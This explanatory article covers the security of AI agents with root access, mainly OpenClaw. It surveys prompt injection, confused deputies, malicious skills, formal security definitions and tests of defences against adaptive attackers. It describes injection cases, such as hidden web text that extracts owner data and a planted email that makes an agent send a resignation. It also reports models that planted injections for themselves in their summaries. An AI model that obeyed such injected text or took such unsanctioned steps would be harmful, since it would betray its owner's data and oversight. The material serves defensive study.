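# Perfect security and defence in depth for AI agents with root access

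## What an AI agent with root access is and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools, so that the model's text becomes actions on a computer, such as opening a file, sending an email or installing software. Some agents can run any command on a machine, read whatever its owner keeps there and use the owner's accounts. People commonly call this "root access". OpenClaw, one of the most widely used agents of this kind, is an open-source program that people install on their own computer or a rented server and instruct through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging service. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) dates its public release to November 2025 and reports more than 330,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

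Such an agent is useful because it acts without waiting for its owner, so an error or attack can also lose files, leak mail or make a payment before anyone notices. OpenClaw's developers have written that there is no "perfectly secure" way to set it up. What this means in practice depends on how the agent works, what it can reach and who can influence it.

### The agent loop and the shell

Suppose the owner writes "find my last electricity bill and tell me the total". A program on the owner's machine, the agent runtime, sends the model one long text containing standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the conversation so far and the new request. The model replies with text that may include a tool call, which is the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the call might be to search the Documents folder for file names containing "electricity". The model cannot run the search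 itself, so the runtime runs it, adds the resulting list of files to the long text and sends everything back to the model. The model then returns another call, to open the newest file. The cycle ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call. This may take two rounds or hundreds, and nobody has to look at the rounds in between.

The model receives all its input as this one text, including the owner's request, the contents of a web page and the output of the last command. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes these as inputs of mixed trust. OpenClaw also keeps a long-term memory of preferences and past conversations and feeds parts of it into later tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that a harmful sentence in this memory can keep shaping the agent's behaviour long after its source has disappeared.

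A tool can be narrow, like a calendar lookup that accepts only a date. The widest tool in common use is the shell, a program that passes typed commands to the operating system. A single line in a shell can delete a folder, send a file over the internet, start a program in any language installed on the machine, or chain several such commands together. An agent with a shell needs hardly any other tools, because it can write and run a small program to do what a missing tool would have done. This flexibility accounts for most of the agent's usefulness, but it also means no one can list in advance everything the agent might do.

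### Root access and reach

On Linux and similar systems, root is the administrator account. The operating system checks permissions before it lets a program open a file or change a setting, but it waives nearly all of these checks for root. A program that runs as root can read every file on the machine, replace parts of the operating system, create and delete accounts, and erase the logs that would show what it did. A program that runs under an ordinary account can read and change that account's files, run software and use the network, but it cannot access system files or other people's files. Used loosely, "root access" also covers any access broad enough to run arbitrary commands with the owner's files and credentials, whatever the account's name.

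The loose sense is more useful, as a comparison of two agents shows. One runs as root on a virtual machine that its owner rented this morning and that contains only the operating system and the agent. The other runs under an ordinary account on the owner's laptop, where the browser is logged in to a mailbox and a bank.

If the first agent wrecks its machine, the owner deletes the machine and rents another. The agent could still attack other computers over the internet, and the machine probably holds the key through which the owner pays for the model. But the agent has no access to private letters it could leak or savings it could transfer.

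The second agent cannot alter any system files, but it can read the owner's tax returns and photographs. OpenClaw's developers warn that if the browser profile already holds logged-in sessions, the model can access those accounts and their data. One of OpenClaw's browser modes attaches to the Chrome profile the owner uses every day, where the agent "can act as you in whatever that host Chrome profile can reach". An agent that can read the owner's mailbox can often enter accounts nobody ever connected to it, because many online services send password resets by email. OpenClaw's own folder on the laptop may also contain login tokens for messaging services, keys for model providers and transcripts of past sessions, and the account that runs OpenClaw can normally read all of it.

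File permissions were designed for computers that many people shared. They protect users from one another and the system from its users. They do little to protect an owner from a program running under the owner's account, as most personal agents do. Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an agent could damage or disclose with its access. The laptop agent's blast radius is by far the larger of the two, even though its account has fewer privileges.

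### Four sources of harm

Li and colleagues sort the risks of OpenClaw-like agents into four classes. Their paper is conceptual and claims no empirical validation, so it gives no indication of how often each kind of harm occurs, but the division is a serviceable one. With an example for each, and with the last class widened a little, it runs as follows:

- Text from outsiders: a web page contains a hidden line that directs the agent to post the owner's saved passwords to a stranger's address.
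- Malicious add-ons: an extension that promises to tidy the calendar also copies the owner's documents to its author.
- Ordinary software flaws and misconfiguration: the owner leaves the agent's control panel open to the internet without a password.
- The agent's own mistakes or unsanctioned steps: the owner asks for a tidier folder, and the agent deletes the only copy of the family photographs.

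### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Outsiders can cause harm through prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as if its user had written it. Willison defines it as an attack against applications built on top of language models (*163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a page of his weblog). The model itself produces only text, and the damage comes from the application that carries it out.

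The simplest form of prompt injection is a message to the agent, such as a request from a stranger in a group chat to list the files on the disk. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instruction in something the agent will read and never contacts the agent directly. Wang and colleagues describe an agent whose owner wants a summary of a web page. Hidden text on the page instructs the agent to disclose what it knows about the owner, and once the agent complies, it is no longer following the owner's request. In another variant, the attacker imitates the special markers that separate the user's words from the output of tools, so that the attacker's text appears to come from the user.

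An agent can receive hostile instructions even if its owner is the only person with access to it. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* acknowledges that search results, mails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry them. Nothing in the long text the model reads reliably marks which words have the owner's authority.

Computer scientists knew the underlying pattern, called the confused deputy, well before language models. A confused deputy is a program that a person with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates other people's code. The compiler had permission to write to the file with the customers' bills, and its users did not. One user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The attacker doesn't need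 to steal a password or defeat a permission check, because the system checks only whether the compiler has permission to write to the file.

An agent with a mailbox and a shell is in the same position as the compiler. The sender of an email has no account on the laptop, but the agent can act on the email using its own account. The operating system allows this because the agent's account is authorised to take those actions. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's "delegated tool authority".

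### Add-ons, flaws and the agent's own errors

OpenClaw's users extend it with skills, small packages that other people publish. A skill consists of a description of when to use it, instructions in ordinary language for the model, and supporting files that may include scripts. A malicious skill can do harm if the machine runs its script or if the model follows its instructions. The second case is a kind of prompt injection that the owner installs by hand. OpenClaw also accepts plugins, which run inside its central process, and its developers advise owners to treat them as trusted code. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the network company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills contained at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and careless authors produce many of them, so this figure does not show how many skills are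 malicious.

OpenClaw itself has had many ordinary flaws. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, describes it as an experimental system that began as a hobby project and was released without extensive security testing. By late April 2026, the tracking service OpenCVE listed more than 400 entries for it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. IMDA says the developers have since patched many of these, but new ones keep turning up. The count partly reflects OpenClaw's popularity, since more people look for flaws in popular software, but a single flaw can still be serious. Wang and colleagues cite a report by the security company Oasis that a malicious web page could take over an OpenClaw agent on the visitor's own machine during ordinary browsing, without a browser plug-in or any explicit action by the visitor.

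An agent can cause harm through its own errors, without an attacker. Li and colleagues expect these errors most when instructions are vague, when the agent sees only part of the screen, or when a task has many dependent steps. A chatbot that misunderstands a request gives a poor answer, but an agent may overwrite the wrong files or send a confidential document to the wrong person. An agent may also take unsanctioned steps, which nobody asked for and which a misunderstanding does not obviously explain. Willison relays an example from OpenAI. When a task grows too long for the model to take in at once, the agent summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. During training, OpenAI caught some of its models planting prompt injections for themselves in those summaries.

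### OpenClaw's documented position

In May 2026, the security page of OpenClaw's documentation described the software as "both a product and an experiment" and stated, "There is no 'perfectly secure' setup." It advised owners to be deliberate about who can talk to the bot, where the bot may act, and what it can touch. It also recommended starting with the smallest access that works and widening it as they gain confidence.

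By July the sentence no longer stood near the top of OpenClaw's *Security*, and the current landing page has a reassurance instead: "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape." The change is mostly in tone. The developers still tell owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and they still do not regard prompt injection as solved.

The defaults behind the reassurance mostly control who can reach the agent. Every installation has a gateway, a permanently running program that receives messages, checks who sent them and passes them to the agent. On a regular installation, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. On most messaging services, an unknown sender gets a pairing code in reply, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender.

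Once a message gets through, the agent can by default run commands on the host, the machine where the gateway runs, without asking anyone for approval. OpenClaw's name for this setting is "YOLO mode". The owner also has to switch on sandboxing, which runs the tools in a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach. The developers say they intentionally left approval prompts off for a single trusted owner, and they do not regard this as a vulnerability. An owner can turn approvals on, but the developers acknowledge that an approval covers only the exact request and, as far as possible, one local file. It does not track everything that a script may load once it runs. For strong boundaries, they recommend sandboxing and separate machines.

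All of this assumes that the people operating a gateway can be trusted. In May, OpenClaw's documentation provided for one trusted operator per gateway. It now provides for "a single operator or a mutually trusting team", but the developers still state that the software is not a "hostile multi-tenant security boundary".

A gateway is "not a hostile multi-tenant security boundary", which means it does not protect its users from each other. By default, an agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can read and search the transcripts of every other agent on the same gateway, including conversations with other people. Users who do not trust each other need separate gateways, and ideally separate accounts or machines.

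The developers also treat anyone who can modify OpenClaw's configuration files as a trusted operator. But an agent with an unrestricted shell, running under the account that owns those files, can normally modify them too. If the agent follows instructions in an outsider's text, that outsider may in effect become a trusted operator.

The same assumption explains how the project handles reports of prompt injection. If a researcher shows only that hostile text made the agent do something harmful, the developers close the report without action. They want evidence that the attack also got past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This has some logic, because the owner allowed the agent to run commands and the attack broke no boundary that OpenClaw promised to enforce. The rule also limits the list of defects to things the developers can fix. But the harm to the owner, such as deleted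 files, is the same, and the rule leaves the owner with a large part of the risk that this kind of agent brings.

OpenClaw's developers recommend starting an agent's defence with identity (who can talk to the agent), then scope (where it can act, with which tools and on which devices), and finally the model. They assume that someone will manipulate the model, so the design should keep the damage small. They base this order on experience, since most failures, they say, amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

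Identity checks stop that stranger, but they don't stop a hostile document that an approved colleague forwards in good faith. Protection then depends on limits to the agent's scope, which is where the defaults are loosest. Commands run without approval and the sandbox is off, unless the owner adopts one of the stricter configurations that the developers also publish.

OpenClaw's advice on models has also shifted. Its page on prompt injection now recommends the choice of model as the "first and cheapest layer", which seems to conflict with "model last". The developers cite a public contest in 2026 with 272,000 attacks, in which the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. They also cite success rates above 80% against leading defences once human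 attackers adapt to them. The two pieces of advice are compatible if "first" means the easiest step to take and "last" means the layer to rely on least. The owner can switch to a better model by changing one setting, but the developers reserve hard limits on tools and access for "anything whose blast radius you would not accept on a bad day".

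## What it means to call a computer system secure

OpenClaw's developers write that no "perfectly secure" setup exists, but they do not define the term. People can check a claim that a system is secure only if it has three parts. The security policy defines what must never happen. The threat model specifies who may attack, what they control and what they can see. The assumptions cover everything else that has to hold, such as the processor working as its manual describes. A guarantee is a property that holds, given those assumptions, for every behaviour the threat model allows.

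Whether a laptop is secure depends on the policy it must enforce and what the attacker can do. For example, an agent might run on its owner's laptop under an account that cannot open the owner's tax folder. If the policy forbids any tax file from reaching another machine, the attacker can send the owner mail and publish web pages, and the operating system enforces its file permissions, the laptop is plausibly secure. It probably isn't if the policy also covers the mailbox, because the agent can read and send the owner's mail. If the attacker can take the laptop for a night and its disk is unencrypted, they can read the tax files too.

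Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force to define the threats before designing the system. The makers of commercial systems had assumed that any violation would be accidental, so their controls could contain accidental errors but could not withstand a deliberate attack.

### Perfect secrecy

In cryptography, "perfect" has an exact meaning. People used to judge a cipher by intuition and by whether known attacks had failed, as the course chapter *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems* recounts. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, put a mathematical theory in place of this. Let M be the message and C the ciphertext, the scrambled text that an eavesdropper can see. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

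P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m).

The left side is the probability of the message for someone who has seen the ciphertext, and the right side is its probability for someone who has not. If the two are always equal, the ciphertext does not help an eavesdropper guess the message, however much computing power the eavesdropper has.

Suppose the message is a single bit, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the eavesdropper already gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The sender and receiver have tossed a fair coin in advance and share the result as a one-bit key K. If K is 0, the sender transmits the message as it is. If K is 1, the sender flips it. Now the eavesdropper sees a 1. Either the message was 1 and the key 0, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or the message was 0 and the key 1, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. So

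P(M = 1 | C = 1) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9,

which is what the eavesdropper believed before. A transmitted 0 gives the same result. The secrecy depends on the coin being fair. If the key were 0 four times out of five, the probability of "yes" would rise to about 0.97 after a 1 and fall to about 0.69 after a 0, so the eavesdropper would have learned something.

Perfect secrecy requires at least one random key bit for every message bit, which is what a scheme called the one-time pad uses. With ten-bit messages and a nine-bit key, there are 1,024 possible messages but only 512 keys. An eavesdropper could try every key on the ciphertext, get at most 512 candidate messages, and rule out the rest. The two parties also need a fresh key each time, because anyone who combines two ciphertexts made with the same key can cancel the key out and see where the messages differ. These requirements limit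 the scheme's usefulness, since people who can securely exchange a key as long as the message could often have exchanged the message instead.

Even perfect secrecy is relative to a policy, a threat model and assumptions about the key. The policy is only that an eavesdropper must learn nothing about the message. The threat model allows unlimited computing power but no interference with the ciphertext, and the key must be random, secret and used once. A thief who copies the key can read everything without contradicting the theorem, which assumes a secret key. An attacker who can alter the ciphertext in transit can flip the bit, changing "yes" to "no" or "no" to "yes", without learning which was sent.

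### Noninterference

A shared computer needs a policy for many users who constantly read and write data and run programs, whereas a cipher protects one message between two parties. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed building such policies from statements of noninterference. One group of users with a certain set of commands does not interfere with another group if nothing the first group does with those commands affects what the second group can see.

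To state this exactly, let w be any sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it. Let purge(w) be the same sequence after someone has struck out every command from set A that a member of group G gave. Let out(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has run w. Then G, using A, does not interfere with u if

out(u, w) = out(u, purge(w)) for every w.

Suppose Ben can create, write and delete a file that did not exist at the start, and the policy is that these commands must not interfere with Ann. Whenever Ann requests the file, the system must return "no such file", whatever Ben has done. This condition also rules out leaks that a list of permissions would miss. If Ben fills the disk and Ann then gets an error because the disk is full, she has learned something about Ben's activity without opening any of his files.

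The definition's strictness makes it attractive but also limits its use. An agent that summarises incoming mail cannot satisfy noninterference between the sender and the owner, because the summary has to change when the mail does. A usable policy for such an agent must let the mail influence the summary but not, for example, which files the agent sends out. Goguen and Meseguer allow for conditional policies, but they leave out the problems of checking who a user is and of users inferring secrets from information they are allowed to have.

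### The reference monitor

A policy also needs something to enforce it. Anderson's study made the reference monitor the basis of enforcement. It is a trusted component that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. One can picture the list as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. Anderson set three requirements:

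- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The system invokes it every time, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

He used them to show why Honeywell's GCOS III operating system could not qualify. The hardware checked that each program stayed inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system did work on a program's behalf, so the check did not always take place. Nor could the operating system itself qualify as the monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

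OpenClaw's approval prompts do not qualify either, because an agent with an unrestricted shell can normally switch them off and because they do not track everything a script loads.

According to Anderson, even a sound monitor depends on reliable identification of every user, physical protection of the machine, protected communication lines and properly working hardware. The monitor also enforces whatever the access matrix contains, including permissions that an owner should never have granted.

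### Why no general test for leaks exists

The access matrix changes as people create and share files. Before sharing a file, its owner may want to know who could end up with access to it. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a general procedure could answer such questions. Their model consists of an access matrix and a fixed list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys users and files. A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right.

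They proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. Their proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a user in the matrix, and the symbol in it becomes a right that this user holds over itself. The user for the cell being read also holds a right over itself that represents the machine's current state. For every move the machine can make, a command makes the corresponding change to the matrix. A particular right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system could therefore predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

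The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all cases, but people can still settle particular cases. In one of the paper's examples, whoever creates a file owns it, and only an owner can give others the right to read, write or execute it. Sam owns a file called Data and lets Joe read it. Joe cannot pass that right to someone else without Sam's help, because Joe does not own Data and no command makes anyone the owner of a file that already exists. This argument is a complete proof for this system. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, because those people only have to work on restricted or individual cases.

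Some restricted classes of system do have a general procedure for deciding safety. Harrison and colleagues gave one for systems in which every command makes a single change, though they thought such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in a proof about how hard these single-change systems are to decide, but the main theorem is unaffected. Safety is also decidable if a system cannot create new users or files, but the calculation is probably far too slow to be practical. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a faster case, a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year as Harrison and colleagues' work, for which safety can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

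For agents, the theorem matters less than how narrow the question is. Joe cannot pass on his right to read Data, but he can copy its contents into a file of his own and share the copy, which leaks the data without leaking the right. Harrison and colleagues also leave the "superuser", another name for root, out of their Unix example. Root can give itself any right directly, without a clever sequence of commands.

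### What a verified kernel guarantees

The strongest practical case for proof is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls which memory and devices other programs may use. seL4's developers have proved, with a computer checking every step, that its C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. On some configurations they have also shown that the machine code matches the C code, so they need not trust the compiler. Further proofs show that a program cannot change data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability), or learn other programs' information without authorisation (confidentiality).

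These results hold only on some platforms and depend on a correct setup. If whoever configures the system gives two components write access to each other's data, the kernel cannot stop them from changing it.

seL4's developers write that even with a mathematical proof, "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world," and they list the remaining assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on the ARM version and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as described. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

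The developers report no functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof of correctness in 2009. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. The count is their own, but it is good evidence for their method, because the defects were in the parts that the list of assumptions had marked as unproved. Reviewers can use the list to decide where to look for defects and to distinguish one proof from another. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that people use "verified" for much weaker results, such as a check that a program never divides by zero.

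A kernel like this could confine an agent to the files and connections its owner has chosen. If those include the mailbox, the kernel's proofs do not cover which emails the agent forwards. That would need another policy and proof.

### Hardened, robust, compliant, safe

"Hardened" is one of several words that often stand in for "secure". It describes work done on a system, such as installing patches, closing unused network services and removing unneeded permissions. This work usually makes an attack more difficult, but it doesn't establish that any particular event is impossible. Anderson made the same point about "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break in. Fixing the flaws they find gives no assurance that they found them all. If they fail to get in, he wrote, the security of the system is unknown, because the result depends so much on the team's skill.

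A robust system keeps working when parts fail or inputs are strange. Engineers can often measure robustness by trying many random faults, but an attacker chooses faults deliberately. A fault that occurs once in a million ordinary runs may occur every time if someone has worked out how to trigger it.

"Compliant" means that a system meets the requirements of a law, contract or standard. The value of compliance depends on those requirements. Anderson thought an earlier government report on computer security may have done harm, because its criteria were necessary but not sufficient, so a buyer could check off every one and still have an insecure system.

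In the ordinary sense of the word, as opposed to the technical sense that Harrison and colleagues gave it, a safe system is one that does not cause serious harm, whatever the reason. An agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the only copy of a family's photographs is unsafe even if there is no attacker. Whether it is also insecure depends on the security policy. If the policy forbids only access by outsiders, the deletion does not violate it.

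### A definition for agents

File permissions are a poor guide to whether an agent has done something wrong, because the agent usually has permission either way. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore treat security as a relation between an action and its context. Deleting a certain file may be exactly what the owner wanted, or it may be sabotage that a stranger's web page requested. The context includes the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's memory, the state of the outside systems, the sources whose identity has been confirmed, and a map of which sources may pass information to which. An action is secure in its context if it has four properties:

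- Task alignment: the agent may pursue the user's objective, and its steps so far serve that objective.
- Action alignment: the action itself serves the objective.
- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources.
- Data isolation: the data in the action may go where the action sends it.

Siu and colleagues illustrate these properties with a cooking assistant. If it drifts from ordering ingredients into buying a frying pan, it breaks task alignment. If it looks up the user's medical records when asked for recipes, it breaks action alignment. If it mentions one user's grocery budget to another, it breaks data isolation.

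Source authorisation is harder to define, since a user may reasonably tell the assistant to follow a recipe from an unknown website. The paper's formula therefore allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's objective. But action alignment already requires every action to serve that objective. If A means "the action serves the objective" and S means "all its instructions come from authenticated sources", the formula requires A and (S or A), which is logically equivalent to A alone, so the source condition as printed adds no restriction.

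In one of the paper's own examples, a recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876", and the assistant pays with that card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though the payment serves the shopping objective, but the action would pass under their formula unless data isolation happened to stop it. A corrected formula would have to separate decisions the user has left to the website, such as the oven temperature, from those only the user may make, such as which card to charge.

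The definition's larger limit is practical, because applying it requires knowing which inputs caused an action, where they came from, and whether the action serves the objective. Siu and colleagues assign these judgements to ideal functions they call oracles, which they acknowledge real systems can only approximate. Working out which part of a long text made a model act is an unsolved problem. Checking actions one at a time can also miss a harmful combination, as when an agent copies a sensitive file into a shared folder and later opens the folder to everyone. Siu and colleagues do not claim that their list of four properties is complete, although it covers the attacks in the 87 papers they analysed. Their definition is best read as specifying what a guarantee for an agent would have to establish.

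### A switched-off computer and an agent that always refuses

A switched-off computer is a test case for any definition of security. If the policy is only that nobody may read the owner's files over the internet, the computer is secure. If the policy also requires that the owner can read them when she needs to, it is not secure. If the policy forbids strangers from reading the files by any route, the answer depends on the threat model, because the computer is secure against an attacker on the internet but not against a burglar who removes an unencrypted disk. The three-part definition gives all of these answers, and each seems right.

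Taken literally, Siu and colleagues' definition makes the security of an agent that refuses every request depend on how it refuses. A message to the user counts as an action, and a refusal does not serve the user's objective, so an agent that declines a harmless request in words violates action alignment, while one that stays silent takes no action and violates nothing. This difference is an accident of the wording, but the case shows that a definition covering confidentiality and integrity without availability needs a separate requirement for usefulness, such as a set of tasks the agent must complete. Without one, a good security result may only mean that the agent does very little.

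### Is a relative notion of security empty?

One objection is that a vendor could choose a policy, threat model and assumptions that make any product count as secure. OpenClaw's rule for prompt injection reports comes close to this, because under it an owner can lose files without the software counting as insecure.

But this shows that the policy is wrong for the owner, and a critic can make that case only because the developers have written the policy down. Goguen and Meseguer would base the policy on users' needs rather than leave the choice to vendors. They would first find out what a community of users needs, then express those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. Only the last step is purely mathematical, and the whole process aims for a system that the users find secure enough for their own purposes.

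Relative claims can also be false. For the same policy, a guarantee is stronger if it holds against more capable attackers or needs fewer assumptions. Some restricted agents also have guarantees of this kind. The objection does succeed when an advertisement or settings menu uses the word "secure" without specifying a policy.

Even a strong guarantee may not be worth its cost. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (2004) asked why almost all systems in service were still extremely vulnerable after thirty years of security research. His main answer was that people find security costly to install and tiresome to live with, and since they have suffered little damage so far, they settle for very little of it. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, he wrote that the trouble with perfect defences is that "they cost too much". Bank safe deposit boxes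 are quite secure, but people use them only for things that they seldom need and that are expensive or hard to replace.

In Lampson's view, practical security balances the cost of protection against the risk of loss, which is the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by its probability. He thought the probability was usually fairly small, because thieves fear punishment. Both the probability and the cost of recovery look higher for an agent with root access. An attacker in another country who hides an instruction on a web page has little reason to fear punishment, and no payment can make a leaked letter private again. An owner who judges the risk by experience with burglars and lost wallets will probably underestimate it.

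## The argument that no agent with root access is secure

Lampson's advice to balance the cost of protection against the risk of loss assumes that people can buy more protection if they want it. A common argument about AI agents denies this for a whole class of them. It has three premises:

1. A useful agent reads text that outsiders can write.
2. A language model does not reliably separate instructions from data.
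3. If the agent has root access and no outside boundary limits it, whatever the model decides takes effect, including changes to the safeguards on the same machine.

An outsider who can place text where the agent will read it therefore has some chance of using the agent's full authority, so no such configuration is secure against them.

The threat model is modest because the outsider can only write text. The policy is that the outsider must never use the agent's authority against the owner's wishes. A guarantee would have to hold for every text the outsider could write, so one text that works would refute it. The premises give reasons to expect that such a text exists, but they don't provide one. The strength of those reasons depends mainly on how badly models separate instructions from data.

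### What the agent reads

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns an agent that works inside a web browser. Such an agent may encounter hostile instructions in anything from a calendar invitation to a forum post, and OpenAI calls this attack surface "effectively unbounded".

The argument doesn't apply to an agent that reads only what its owner types, because an outsider who can only write text has no way to reach it. But it is hard to limit an agent to its owner's text. If the owner asks it to install a program, for example, the agent reads messages written by the installer's author to see whether the installation worked. An agent that only sorts its owner's own notes on a machine with no network connection might stay within this limit, but few people would install OpenClaw just to sort notes.

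An agent could also read outside text and ignore every instruction in it, but many tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. It may have to follow a configuration file, for example, or choose between two actions based on a page's contents. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook such tasks. Many defences had scored well because they suppressed the outside text. On a new benchmark that included these tasks, none of the eight defences tested combined trustworthy protection, usefulness and speed. Owners can therefore make the first premise false, but mostly by giving up work they wanted the agent to do.

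### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Engineers have solved a similar problem with instructions and data in databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's entry into a template such as "find the customer whose surname is ...". In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types an entry that ends the surname early and adds a command of their own, and the database carries out both commands.

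The solution is the parameterised query, also called a prepared statement. The website sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The website sends the surname separately, and the database treats it only as a value to compare with the surnames it has stored. Any SQL in the entry is harmless because the command's structure is already fixed.

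This works because SQL has a strict grammar and the database handles commands and values separately. A language model processes all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. It has no stage that determines what the owner wants before the web page can have any influence. Developers can label the page as data, but the labels are more tokens in the same sequence.

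Natural language also has no clear line between instructions and data for a mechanism to enforce. A surname is never a command, but some text is both data and instructions. If an owner asks an agent to install a program by following the directions on its website, those directions are data because an outsider wrote them, and instructions because the owner wants the agent to follow them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore concludes that separating instructions from data, if it is possible, would stop a large share of prompt injections but probably not all.

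In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. (The agency withholds most employees' surnames.) He argued that comparing the two is dangerous because it can lead people to choose the wrong protections, and suggested treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The compiler in Hardy's story was a confused deputy too, but its programmers could have fixed it, for instance by making it check the user's permissions instead of its own before writing to a file. David C thinks no such fix exists for a language model. He therefore advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a model, and to consider not using language models in any system that cannot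 tolerate the remaining risk.

He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the owner would let the stranger do. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

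Two weeks after the NCSC's post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In one of its own tests, an email planted in a user's inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI's statement has some credibility because the company sells the agent. Both statements are forecasts, though, and the NCSC sees only "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

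### An attempt at a proof

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers, try to replace the forecast with a theorem. They imagine an observer who looks at a model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

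P(error) = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The observer can be right every time only if there is no overlap at all.

For single tokens, the overlap is obvious, since the word "the" starts out with the same representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, representations also reflect the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume that the two sets overlap there too, which is close to what a sceptic would want them to prove. The formula also allows very low error rates. If TV were 0.98, the observer would be wrong one time in a hundred.

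The theorem's definition of security requires only that re-encoding an untrusted text, without changing its meaning, never affects which actions the model authorises. Even a model that obeyed every stranger's instruction, however it was encoded, would meet this definition. The theorem also leaves out designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately or let a program outside the model authorise actions, and some of the agents with proven guarantees use such designs. The theorem gives some formal support to the second premise, but tests on real defences are better evidence.

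### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have tried many ways to make models ignore hostile text. Most report that few attacks get through, but they usually test against a fixed set of old attacks, and a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who had studied them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

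Two of the defences deal with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The other ten deal with prompt injection. For those ten, automated attacks that adapted to the defence gave these results:

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added prompt text (2) | Marks off parts of the text or repeats the owner's request | Above 95% for both |
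| Training (2) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% for one, every case tried for the other |
| Detectors (4) | A separate model screens text for attacks | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks (2) | Runs the model on a secret extra task to see whether outside text has influenced it | 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knows its design; the other failed in every case |

The defences that add prompt text had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and one of the trained models had let through 2%.

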